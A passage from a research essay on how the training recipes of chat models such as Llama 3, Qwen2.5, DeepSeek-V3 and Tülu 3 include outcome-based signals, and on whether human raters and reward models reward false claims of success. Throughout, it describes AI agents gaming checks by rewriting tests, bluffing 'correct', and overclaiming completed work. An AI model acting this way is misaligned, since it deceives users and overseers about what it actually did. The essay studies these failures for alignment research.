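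### When a program leaves something unchecked

If unchecked claims cause the problem, it should also appear when a program does the grading and leaves some claims unchecked. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study this for verifiable rewards in *Honesty Is a Race*. Their model reads a Python function and decides whether it is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm by running the function. It can also answer "correct", which no number of tests can prove.

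The reward pays $b$ for "correct" without any check, $r$ for "buggy" with a counterexample that works, and nothing otherwise. When the function has a bug, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ only if the counterexample works, which happens with probability $p$, so it earns $pr$ on average. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Honest answers should therefore win out when

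$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

Bottman and Oblomkov measured $p$ before training and tested this baseline in seven conditions, covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They define collapse as giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. For one 3-billion-parameter code model, $p$ was 0.735 and $b$ was 0.3. At a ratio of 0.95, the model called none of the buggy programs buggy by step 20. At a ratio of 2, it still called 74% of them buggy after 100 steps.

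The baseline ignores the programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer and the reward rightly favours it, but the lesson spills over to the buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov call the strength of this pull $\kappa$ (kappa). A training step makes the model more honest when

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa,$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull weakens as the model settles its answers on correct programs. A run just above the baseline threshold can therefore get much worse before it recovers. At a ratio of 1.25, the same code model fell from calling 66% of buggy programs buggy to 0% by step 30, then climbed back to 39% by step 100.

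Preference tuning could plausibly have a similar effect. Raters are right to prefer a reply that reports success when the code works. If a model learns from this that raters prefer reports of success, it may also report success more often when the code fails, even if raters seldom reward false reports directly. This is a conjecture, because nobody has measured $\kappa$ for human raters.

The check affects training beyond setting the average reward. On the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a reward that checked the honest answers with a lottery that rewarded them at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, so both offered the same expected reward at the start. At a ratio of 0.95, slightly below the threshold, all four runs with the checker ended 68–85% honest, and all four lottery runs collapsed. With the checker, the model received more reward as its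 honest answers improved, and they improved quickly enough to overtake the bluff, which is the race the paper's title refers to.

On the same puzzles, they also tried rewarding the models only for valid certificates, meaning a proof or a complete list of derivable facts that the checker accepts. The models stayed 90–99.5% honest throughout. This was possible because either answer to a puzzle can come with a certificate. Code has no equivalent, since tests can't certify that a program is correct.

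All of these runs used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but their final honesty rates ranged from 0% to more than 99%, so nobody could have predicted a run's result from the name of the method alone. Two details of the reward were far more informative: what it reinforced without checking, and how large it was compared with the reward for the honest alternative. The same details matter in preference tuning, where a rater who doesn't run the tests also rewards unchecked claims.

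Raters should not simply reward admissions of failure generously, because an admission is also a claim that they can reward without checking. On school mathematics, Bottman and Oblomkov gave a small model a reward in which "I don't know" was always safe and wrong answers lost points. When the penalty was four times the predicted threshold, the model ended up answering "I don't know" on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Rewarding the honest verdict generously also caused errors on code. At a ratio of 3, two code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

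The study is limited as evidence about chat models. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps, and many of the results near the threshold come from a single run. The study used no human raters or learned reward model, and Bottman and Oblomkov say that open-ended tasks remain untested. Honest answers also had to include a working counterexample or some other certificate, whereas a chat model can admit failure without proving anything. The comparison between the rewards for bluffing and for honesty should still apply to preference tuning, but the measured thresholds shouldn't.

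### Whether this makes almost all training outcome-based

The obvious objection is that this argument makes the category too broad. Someone or something judges finished text at nearly every stage after pretraining. If a rater's opinion of a reply counts as an outcome, then RLHF, DPO and RLVR are all outcome-based, and so is fine-tuning on responses that an editor picked because they looked good. Hardly any chat model would be free of outcome-based training, so a researcher who wants to know whether unit-test rewards cause cheating could not use the term to distinguish models that never had those rewards.

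The broad sense still excludes pretraining and fine-tuning on human demonstrations that nobody selected by result, because neither has a grader. It also excludes process supervision, which grades the steps. But few chat models have had only those kinds of training, so these exclusions matter little in practice. Process supervision is also less of an exception than it looks, because a person who grades a reasoning step reads a finished step and can mistake a plausible one for a sound one, just as raters wrongly thought the robot had grasped the object.

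The objection therefore shows that the broad sense of outcome-based training is a poor way to sort models. Researchers have had good reason from the beginning to care where a reward comes from. Christiano and colleagues stopped telling their agents when a robot fell over or a game ended, because those signals would have revealed information about the task and they wanted human feedback to be the only guidance. They would have had no reason to do this if they had seen no difference between preference tuning and checking results.

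The objection doesn't affect the argument about incentives, however. We can accept both points if we consider each behaviour separately. For false claims of success, it matters whether raters compared them with honest alternatives and how often they checked. For editing a test file, it matters whether the model could edit files during graded training or in the responses that raters compared, and whether the raters would have noticed.

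The two behaviours combine when raters judge agents. Someone who reads only an agent's closing summary, or only the last lines of a test run, is in the same position as Lang and colleagues' rater with the log. If the agent made the tests pass by rewriting them, the summary looks the same as after a real repair. A developer who collected preferences this way could truthfully say that no program had ever rewarded the model for passing tests, even though the raters' preferences could have rewarded it for rewriting them.

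## The case that few chat models were only preference-tuned

The arguments so far concern a model whose reward came only from raters. Few of the developers who publish their training methods still make such models. Between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released well-documented models that they offered as ordinary chat models, not reasoning models. In each case, programs that check results helped choose the training data or set the reward. For a study that prompted one of these models, it hardly matters whether a rater's approval counts as an outcome, because the model had already received outcome signals in the narrow sense.

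### Fine-tuning data that passed a check

Meta tuned Llama 3 in six rounds, each with new comparisons by human annotators, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It also tried PPO, but DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better. Code, reasoning and tools made up 36% of the fine-tuning examples and 13% of the comparisons, and programs had checked much of that material. Summarizing the recipe as "fine-tuning and human preferences" would leave out those checks.

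*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta produced about a million coding dialogues for fine-tuning. Llama 3 wrote a solution to a programming problem, along with unit tests. A parser, a linter (a program that flags suspicious code) and the tests then checked the solution. If anything failed, Meta returned the error output to the model for another attempt, and it kept only the dialogues whose final solution passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after correction. Meta added these checks because training its largest model on that model's own unchecked output did not help and could make it worse. For mathematics, Meta kept worked solutions that reached the correct answer.

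Meta's coding procedure left room for cheating. After a failed test, the model could fix the code or change the test. Changing the test was sometimes right, because the model had written it and may have made a mistake. But the filter checked only whether the code and tests agreed at the end. If the model weakened a correct test to accommodate bad code, the dialogue could still pass and be used as a good example in fine-tuning. Meta does not report how often this happened.

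Fine-tuning on filtered data is closer to reinforcement learning than its name suggests. If a model learns to imitate its own passing responses perfectly, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{filtered}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes}]}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{pass}\mid x)}.$$

The exact solution given earlier for reward with a KL penalty approaches this distribution when a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. Every passing response becomes more likely by the same factor, however it passed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model solves a problem properly in 30% of attempts, special-cases the tests in 5% and fails the rest. Special-cased code then makes up 14% of the filtered data. If the model solves a harder problem properly in only 1% of attempts and still special-cases the tests in 5%, special-cased code makes up 83%.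 Real fine-tuning doesn't reproduce the filtered data exactly and mixes in other data, but a weak check on hard problems can select for specification gaming without any reinforcement learning.

Rejection sampling does not always involve checking outcomes, so whether it delivers an outcome signal depends on how the responses are selected. For prompts from its human annotation, Meta sampled 10 to 30 responses and kept the one that its reward model scored highest. Those examples carry the raters' preferences into fine-tuning. The selection can be strong. If the model gives a certain kind of reply 10% of the time and the reward model always ranks it first, Meta's procedure would select it 65% of the time with 10 samples and 96% of the time with 30.

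### Preference pairs that no rater chose

The Qwen Team at Alibaba used checks at both stages. Its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a fine-tuning set of over a million examples. The team validated code with unit tests and used annotated answers to help select mathematical solutions. For instructions such as length limits, a language model wrote verification code, which the team ran on the responses.

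The team then reused these checks to build preference pairs. The fine-tuned model answered new questions in mathematics, coding, logic and instruction following. Answers that passed became the preferred responses and those that failed became the rejected ones, with additional human and automated review. This produced about 150,000 pairs for DPO. The team calls this stage "offline reinforcement learning", which is reasonable because DPO on such pairs trains the model towards passing the checks.

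Qwen2.5 then went through online reinforcement learning, in which a learned reward model, not a program, scored eight responses to each question for truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness and similar qualities. The reward model was trained on the DPO pairs as well as human and automated labels, so its training also reflected the results of the earlier checks. Someone who knew only that Alibaba had used "DPO and a reward model" would mistake this for classic preference tuning.

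Ai2's preference pairs for the chat version of Olmo 3 depart from the classic picture in another way, because many of them needed no judgement. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that Ai2 took the preferred response in these pairs from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B. For other pairs, a GPT model judged the candidates. Ai2 made sure that weak models were among them and used the worst response as the rejected one.

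No program checked the pairs that Ai2 built from model size, but they still carry some information about outcomes. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the larger and smaller Qwen3 models score 71.0% and 15.2% in their reasoning modes. Ai2 turned those modes off to make the chat pairs, but the larger model's answer will still usually be better. The argument about raters who mistake a confident report for a real repair doesn't directly apply here, because the preferences come from model size rather than human judgment. These pairs would encourage fake success only if the larger model faked success more often than the smaller one, and whether it does is an open question.

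### Rewards computed by a program

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, received outcome signals by two routes. DeepSeek first used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to build expert models for areas such as code and mathematics. These models then generated fine-tuning data for V3, drawing on answers from an internal version of R1, which DeepSeek released a month after V3. R1's answers were accurate but long and poorly formatted, so DeepSeek trained the expert models to combine R1's reflection and verification with a more concise style, then used rejection sampling to pick the final examples. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an older chat model wrote the responses and human annotators verified them. The whole set held 1.5 million examples.

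V3 then went through its own reinforcement learning. For some math problems, the model had to put its answer in a box, and a program compared it with the correct one. For LeetCode programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. A learned reward model scored creative writing and other tasks with no definite answer, and also scored free-form answers against a reference.

The algorithm was GRPO, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments. If $G$ answers to the same question earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the $i$-th answer gets the advantage

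$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

If a model makes eight attempts at a coding problem and two pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO therefore gives each passing answer +1.73 and each failing one −0.58, which makes passing answers more likely and failing ones less likely. A failing answer gets −0.58 whether it admits the failure or claims success. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

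V3 learned from models trained with reinforcement learning and was then itself trained with rewards based on program checks, although Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call it "pre-RL" and Thaman calls it "SFT-focused".

Ai2 used similar rewards without building a reasoning model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the last stage of its training recipe. The tasks were school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter version of its next chat model on the same mix of tasks.

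For Olmo 3 Instruct, reinforcement learning covered general chat, mathematics and code. Ai2 describes Instruct as a non-reasoning model for everyday use, but started its chat training from a checkpoint already fine-tuned for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, rather than from a base model. In a test at the 7-billion-parameter size, starting from that checkpoint raised the average benchmark score, measured after chat fine-tuning, from 44.5 to 47.8. The model's answers stayed short and contained no reasoning traces, so a user could not have inferred this earlier training from them.

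### Text that other models wrote

A developer can also train one model on another's output, which can pass on the effects of outcome training without the developer checking any answers. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write solutions to about 220,000 math problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python programs for another 35,000 tasks. Ai2 also taught Olmo 3 to use tools by training it on well over 200,000 example trajectories from several GPT models.

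Most of those trajectories were simulated, with a language model inventing the user's request, the assistant's messages and the tool's replies. No real tool ran, so nothing outside the text could confirm that the assistant had done what it reported. The fine-tuned model may have learned good habits from them, and Ai2 asked for examples in which the assistant declines because it lacks information or a suitable tool. But in such data, a true report differs little from one that is only convincing.

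There is good evidence that distillation transfers skills. DeepSeek fine-tuned an older chat model, V2.5, on data from its reinforcement-trained experts and compared it with a version trained on short reasoning. Distillation raised the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 31.1% to 37.4%. It also roughly doubled the average length of MATH-500 answers, from 769 to 1,510 tokens, so V2.5 picked up the experts' style as well as their accuracy. The comparison did not measure cheating, and a tendency to cheat may not transfer as readily as mathematical skill.

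Even pretraining data can include text from tuned models. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that V3-Base, the base model for both V3 and R1, was pretrained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. However, some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI models, and the paper concedes that V3-Base may have acquired knowledge from other powerful models this way. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such answers in the final phase of pretraining. For Qwen2.5, the Qwen Team deliberately added pretraining data generated by two tuned Qwen2 models, one of them specialized in mathematics, and filtered it with reward models.

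Pretraining involves no reward, so V3-Base learned to predict the OpenAI answers in its web data just as it learned to predict every other page. Such text is a reason to doubt that a recent base model is a perfectly clean starting point, but it is much weaker evidence of an outcome signal than Qwen2.5's pairs or V3's test cases. If any contact with it counted as outcome-based training, the term would be useless, because almost no model pretrained on recent web pages would be free of such training.

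### Closer to pure preference tuning, and undisclosed

Older models fit the "only preference-tuned" description better. Besides InstructGPT, the best-known example is Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. According to Meta's report, the company fine-tuned the model mainly on human demonstrations, trained reward models for helpfulness and safety on human comparisons, and then used those reward models for rejection sampling and PPO. For Llama 3, Meta kept a similar annotation process and nearly the same reward-model objective. It also switched from PPO to DPO, but the checked code and mathematics in Llama 3's fine-tuning data matter more to whether the model was only preference-tuned.

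Little is public about how the closed models in many studies of cheating were trained. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o mentions aligning the model to human preferences after pretraining. Anthropic's model card for the Claude 3 family, which has an addendum on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles. Neither company has published a stage-by-stage account of training that would show whether programs checked these models' results. This was normal at the time. Lambert and colleagues note that, as of 20 November 2024, no developer had released the post-training data for any model in the top 50 of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

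This lack of disclosure leaves open whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with verifiable rewards, as open models of the same period were. It also limits what we know about models trained on their output. Tülu 3's recipe is public down to the individual data sets, but nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can say what rewards were used to train the models that wrote its mathematical solutions and Python programs.

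In the table, "no" means that the developer describes its rewards and that none of them comes directly from a program's check.

| Model | Source of fine-tuning data | Source of preference pairs | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Contractors' demonstrations | Contractors' rankings | No |
| Llama 2-Chat | Mainly human demonstrations; later, samples that reward models selected | Human annotators | No |
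| Llama 3 | Mostly model-written; checks filtered much of the code and mathematics | Human annotators | No |
| Qwen2.5 | Over 1 million examples, with checks on code, mathematics and instructions | About 150,000 pairs from passed and failed checks; human and automated labels for the reward model | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reinforcement-trained experts and an internal R1; an older chat model for other tasks | Preference data for a reward model, of unstated origin | Yes |
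| Tülu 3 | Public data sets; solutions by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Responses from several models, with a GPT model as judge | Yes |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Public data sets and output from GPT models, on top of reasoning fine-tuning | Large model over small model; a GPT model as judge | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

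The two middle columns show that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 don't belong in the same class as InstructGPT, although the last column alone would put them there.

### Whether a small dose matters

Defenders of the "only prompted" label can accept all of this and reply that the outcome-based training was too limited, or too unlike the task, to matter. A model rewarded for school mathematics wrote one answer at a time, with no test files to edit and no log to conceal. They can therefore question whether those rewards explain what it does as an agent in a code repository.

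Ai2's benchmark scores after each stage partly support this reply. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the verifiable stage raised the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark whose training problems were used in that stage, from 84.3% to 87.6%. The score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark outside the rewarded tasks, stayed at 83.9%, and the average over all benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the average did not change.

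Olmo 3.1 Instruct, an updated 32-billion-parameter version, received more reinforcement learning. This training raised its AIME 2025 score from 23.3% to 57.9%, but its score on a function-calling benchmark rose only from 58.6% to 58.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 20.4% to 32.5% on AIME, but only from 49.6% to 49.8% on function calling. Large gains in mathematics evidently don't always bring gains in tool use.

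But these numbers measure capability, and a model's honesty can change even when its capability doesn't. In the arithmetic-puzzle experiment by Feng and colleagues, the rate of admitted failure varied widely between runs with similar success rates. An unchanged function-calling score therefore can't show that a model's reports about its tool use stayed the same.

The number of training steps is also an uncertain guide, because a short run with an exploitable reward may do more harm than a long run with a sound one. Wu and Tang's small models learned to replace tests within about 25 steps, but they had write access to the tests during training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards. For R1, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that more steps with a learned reward model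 could lead to reward hacking.

Mixing tasks may also limit the damage. An Olmo 3 reasoning model that Ai2 trained on several domains at once earned less reward in each domain than models trained on that domain alone, but did about as well or better on the benchmarks. *Olmo 3* suggests that mixing may have prevented some reward hacking, although Ai2 inferred this from rewards and benchmark scores rather than from counts of cheating. If mixing does have this effect, a modest share of mathematics and code in a broad mix is less worrying than the same tasks on their own.

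"A small dose" describes Tülu 3's last stage much better than it describes the other recipes. That stage used about 10,000 prompts, according to Lambert's book, while the Tülu 3 paper counts 939,344 prompts for fine-tuning and 354,192 preference instances (the book gives a much higher figure of about a million preference pairs). Llama 3 had about a million coding dialogues that passed checks, and Qwen2.5 had 150,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was chosen based largely on the check. Those quantities are not obviously small, even if neither model received a verifiable reward during reinforcement learning.

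Tülu 3 also allows a direct test of the reply. Ai2 published weights for the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter models after fine-tuning, after DPO and after the verifiable stage. Experimenters could give the last two checkpoints of one size the same agent tasks and count how often each makes false reports or edits tests. Any reliable difference would come from the verifiable stage, because the two checkpoints share all earlier training, including training on solutions that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote.

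## Whether raters and reward models favour false claims of success

Whether preference tuning rewards false claims of success depends on which replies graders prefer, and the examples so far have used invented numbers for those preferences. In the most direct experiment, raters and reward models would choose between two replies about a task the model had failed, identical except that one admits the failure and the other claims success. No published study seems to have done this. The closest evidence comes from research on chat answers that sound confident, agree with the user or cite sources, and from a few studies in which people or language models judged the work of agents.

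The findings differ by type of grader, which matters because developers collect preferences from paid annotators, from ordinary users and from other language models.

### Paid annotators

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of 1,500 outputs from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each output was. The researchers also annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rate.

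The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive outputs. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious outputs were shorter, but the crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious ones. Assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68, but this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more assertive.

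In a separate experiment on 900 outputs, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other type of error, and factual errors lowered it much less. Annotators also agreed more about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), which take effort to check. A model that reports a failed repair has not refused the request, but its reply disappoints the user in a similarly obvious way, while a false claim of success contains an error that someone has to find.

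Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a related bias against uncertain language in the human choices in existing RLHF datasets. Raters who know the right answer may not share this bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), human judges who had a reference answer assessed 100 answers, and expressions of certainty or doubt made no significant difference to their judgements. The sample is small, but the result suggests that raters penalize doubt mainly when they can't tell whether the answer is right.

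A wrong answer can also please users by agreeing with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) compared replies that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written replies that endorsed it. Both people and preference models (another name for reward models) chose the endorsement "a non-negligible fraction of the time".

A much larger analysis found a fairly weak overall preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score how far the replies in 41,783 exchanges, drawn from three collections of human comparisons, validated what the user had claimed. The model matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test examples. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, the preferred reply was the more validating one in 35.5% of comparisons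 and the less validating one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

Excluding ties, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more validating reply 59% of the time. That would be enough to matter under strong optimization, since in the earlier checking example a false claim needed to win only 57.5% of comparisons to appear in most reports of failed tasks. The parallel is loose, however, because replies in HH-RLHF differ in many ways, and the more validating ones may have had other qualities that raters were right to value.

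Raters also had good reason to prefer agreement when the user was right. In HH-RLHF, they favoured the more validating reply by 14.5 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, annotators favoured the less validating reply to those invalid claims by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that data full of valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. Bottman and Oblomkov saw this kind of spillover from correct programs to buggy ones.

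### Ordinary users

Votes from Chatbot Arena, the third collection in that analysis, are less reassuring. The overall gap was 8.6 points, close to that of HH-RLHF, but it was 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. It also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did. In HH-RLHF, the gap shrank as the stakes rose. The collections differ in their users, prompts and instructions, so we can't tell which of these explains the contrast.

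Citations are a closer parallel to a claim that tests pass, because both imply that evidence exists without requiring readers to look at it. *Search Arena* (2025) modelled users' votes on answers from chat models with web search. Citations that supported the accompanying claim made a vote more likely (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations had almost the same effect (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

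Users in other settings were more discerning. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges penalized answers whose in-text citations didn't match their reference lists. A reader can notice that mismatch in the answer itself, but has to open a source to discover that it is irrelevant. This difference in effort may partly explain the results, though SciArena's users may also know more about the literature or care more about it.

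### Reward models

A bias in the reward model matters even if the raters didn't share it. Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached high or low confidence scores to responses and compared the rewards. Every reward model they tested favoured high stated confidence, though to different degrees.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, show that the problem persists in more recent reward models. They tested four that scored near the top of a standard benchmark and an older one built on DeBERTa, using about 27,000 questions with known answers. For each question, they compared a direct answer with the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They also tested what happened when a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model would otherwise have judged correctly.

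| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (percentage points) | Hedged wrong answer scores above the direct version (range over four benchmarks) | Prefers the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 27–39% | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2–10% | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3–24% | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 6–63% | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 1–10% | 31% |

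The middle column comes closest to the choice between admitting failure and claiming success, because both answers are wrong and only one expresses doubt. The direct answer usually scored higher, except with AllenAI-Llama-8B on one benchmark. A hedged answer could score lower than a direct one even when the hedged answer was correct and the direct one was wrong. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time, although it led the benchmark's public ranking when Fein and colleagues wrote.

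These percentages measure how often the reward gap $\Delta$ between a confident and a doubtful answer is positive, not how large it is. A reward model that always scores the confident answer 0.01 points higher would look worse in the table than one that scores it 2 points higher on 80% of questions, but would affect training much less.

The bias against hedged answers is also fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward models' activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. The accuracy lost to hedging fell to less than 2 points in every model, and average accuracy on the general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The same method failed for the bias towards agreeing with users, because removing the agreement signal also made the reward models worse at telling when the user was right.

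Some of these biases may come from the reward models rather than from the people whose choices they were trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models and language-model judges with human majorities on responses that differed in features such as flattery, length and vagueness. The models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of evaluations, and in more than half of those concerning vagueness or jargon. The study also found that the preferred and rejected responses in human data contained these features in unequal amounts, so a reward model could learn them as shortcuts even if the raters were careful.

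### Language models as judges

Developers now often have a language model compare responses in place of a human rater, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. The way a response is presented can also influence these judges. The study that found human judges unaffected by expressions of doubt found that language-model judges were biased against such expressions. For code, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) added misleading features to programs and asked language models whether the programs were correct. Comments declaring the code correct typically made the verdicts more favourable, although they did not change what the code did.

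Advani comes closest to the missing experiment. Besides the AppWorld runs, he studied customer-service agents on τ²-bench, where a program checks whether the agent made the changes the customer needed. Five language-model judges read a sample that included roughly 95 false successes and 105 honest failures, and rated how likely each task was to be complete. In random pairs of one false success and one honest failure, the judges rated the false success higher about 70% to 82% of the time, depending on the judge and the prompt. Both tasks had failed, so a judge that recognized failure equally well in both would rate the false success higher about half the time.

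The false claim itself can't be the whole explanation, because the result held in all five prompt conditions, including one without the closing message and one without any of the agent's own words. Runs that end in an honest failure may contain more visible signs of trouble, such as a transfer to a human agent. Advani also asked whether the task was completed, not which run was preferred, and a judge that correctly recognizes an admitted failure may still prefer it to a false claim.

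A smaller test in the same paper better isolates the effect of the closing message. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the endings of honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the agents' actions unchanged. The new endings misled two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, into changing their verdicts in 11 of 45 cases each (24%).

### When graders see more or receive better instructions

If graders favour false claims because they can't see what happened, showing them more should help. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) provide some evidence for this in *GAUGE*. At Amazon, they had three annotators independently rate 150 τ²-bench conversations. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations the annotators found satisfactory, almost the same as the 57.3% in the whole sample. Ratings of clarity, respect and perceived helpfulness were about as uninformative. Among the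 deliberately degraded versions, the highest rating went to a conversation that stopped partway through the task.

People's satisfaction in these ratings had almost nothing to do with success, but the ratings don't show that people preferred failure. The researchers then compared two language-model judges on a larger set of conversations, 40.2% of which had failed. One judge played a customer and saw neither the task nor the tool calls. Of the conversations it accepted, 32.7% had failed. The other judge saw both and had instructions to prioritise task resolution and company policy. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed.

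Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that access to evidence determines how reliable a judge is. Their comparison can't quite establish this, because the better judge also had different instructions. Advani found that evidence alone helped little. His judges could read the tool results, and in one condition they also had the full task specification, but they still struggled to tell false successes from real ones. Their best score was 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The better judge in *GAUGE* scored 0.73, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the *GAUGE* judge also had to identify failures that the agents had admitted, which are easier to spot.

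Judges can be told to reward honesty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) prompts a language model to assess whether a response's confidence matches its correctness, using a scale that credits a response for precisely acknowledging its own errors. But a judge can apply this standard only if it knows whether the response is correct. Advani's judges did little better when given a checklist of things to verify or warned that agents sometimes claim completion falsely.

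More time might help human raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the reasons annotators may fall back on superficial features, and recommends letting them answer "unsure". This plausibly explains why they miss errors, but it doesn't show how much extra time would improve their choices.

### From chat answers to agents' reports

For chat answers, there is good evidence that recent reward models favour direct answers over hedged ones even when both are wrong, and that crowdworkers overlook more factual errors in assertive text. Applying this to agents' reports is less straightforward, partly because hedging is different from admitting failure. A reward model that penalizes a vague hedge like "I'm not entirely sure" might score "the test for even-length lists still fails" quite highly, because that admission is definite and useful.

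The way developers collect comparisons could also affect whether raters catch false claims of success. If a rater sees two replies with the same code, and one admits that a test fails while the other claims that every test passes, the contradiction is a strong reason to run the tests. The rater doesn't have that reason if the replies contain different code, because both statements could be true. Experiments that score one response at a time, or compare answers to trivia questions, don't capture this difference.

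On the other hand, agents' reports are often harder to check than chat answers. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent didn't open every file, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs its report either claimed full coverage or failed to mention the gap. A rater who read only those reports couldn't have known that the agent had skipped files. However, these figures don't show that raters or reward models encouraged this behaviour.

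Advani's rewritten endings would be a good starting point for the missing experiment, because the two endings in each pair differ only in the agent's report, not in its actions. Researchers could test which ending raters choose and which one reward models score higher, once with the record of the agent's actions and once without it.

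## Whether preference tuning teaches models to mislead

A model doesn't necessarily learn its raters' biases. Raters who like confident reports usually like correct work too, so a model that can do the work can earn their approval honestly. Training may then improve the work, and the bias may have little effect. To find out whether tuning improved the work or taught the bias, researchers have to compare the model's output before and after tuning and check both against the truth.

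### Annotators with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of this kind. It used two tasks with known answers. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the model had to pick one of two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. On APPS, a programming benchmark, the model had to write a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every unit test for the problem, 34 on average.

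They trained models with three different rewards:

- for QuALITY, a task-specific reward model fitted to people's judgements of answers and arguments;
- also for QuALITY, a general reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena;
- for APPS, a program that gave a reward of 1 if the code passed the two simplest unit tests.

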